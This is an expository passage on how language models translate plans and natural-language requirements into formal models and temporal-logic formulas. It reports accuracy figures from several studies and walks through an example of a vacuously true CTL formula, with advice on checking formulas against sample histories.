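Language models can also write the formal model and the requirement. This saves experts work, but a translation error can make the verdict meaningless. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) gave plain-language plans from the PlanBench benchmark to GPT-4o and GPT-5. The language models turned each plan into a NuSMV model, with a variable for the current stage and conditions for each action, and wrote an LTL formula of the form F goal. NuSMV then checked whether the plan was valid.

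| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with NuSMV | 52.06% | 95.89% |
| Cases with no verdict because of translation errors | 34.61% | 6.87% |
| Accuracy when the language model judged the plan itself | 80.37% | 99.59% |

The accuracy figures for NuSMV leave out the cases with no verdict. If we count those as errors, accuracy falls to about 34% for GPT-4o and 89% for GPT-5. Both language models did better without the model checker. Ramani and colleagues also found that several of GPT-5's formal models passed the check without fully capturing the plan's intent.

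Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, give a clear example of how a wrong formula can pass. The requirement allows manual override of an automatic mode except under two conditions called EMCON and HERO. GPT-5 mini wrote a formula that becomes, in CTL,

AG((automatic ∧ ¬emcon ∧ ¬hero) → AX override_permitted).

Suppose the system permits override during EMCON, which the requirement forbids. The formula's trigger is then false, so the formula is still true. To forbid this, the specification also needs AG((emcon ∨ hero) → ¬override_permitted). Across six language models, 17% of the attempts at this requirement were correct. People make the same mistake. The rescue teams' formula for manual control also required permission in the normal case without forbidding it in an emergency.

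Average single-attempt accuracy on all 15 of Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements ranged from 63% for GPT-5 mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. When Zhan and colleagues tested translation of their household rules, GPT-5 correctly translated 99.3% of the rules about order but only 36.7% of the rules about forbidden states. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), which covers 112 aerospace requirements, reports that language models identify the basic statements well but do poorly at combining them into a correct formula.

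Zhan and colleagues could measure this because they had a correct formula for each rule, and a program could test whether any path satisfied one formula but not the other. A designer with a new requirement has no correct formula to compare against, but can write a few short histories, some that obey the requirement and some that break it, and check the formula on each. A history in which the system permits override during EMCON would reveal GPT-5 mini's mistake, and even someone who can't read the formula can tell that this history should fail.
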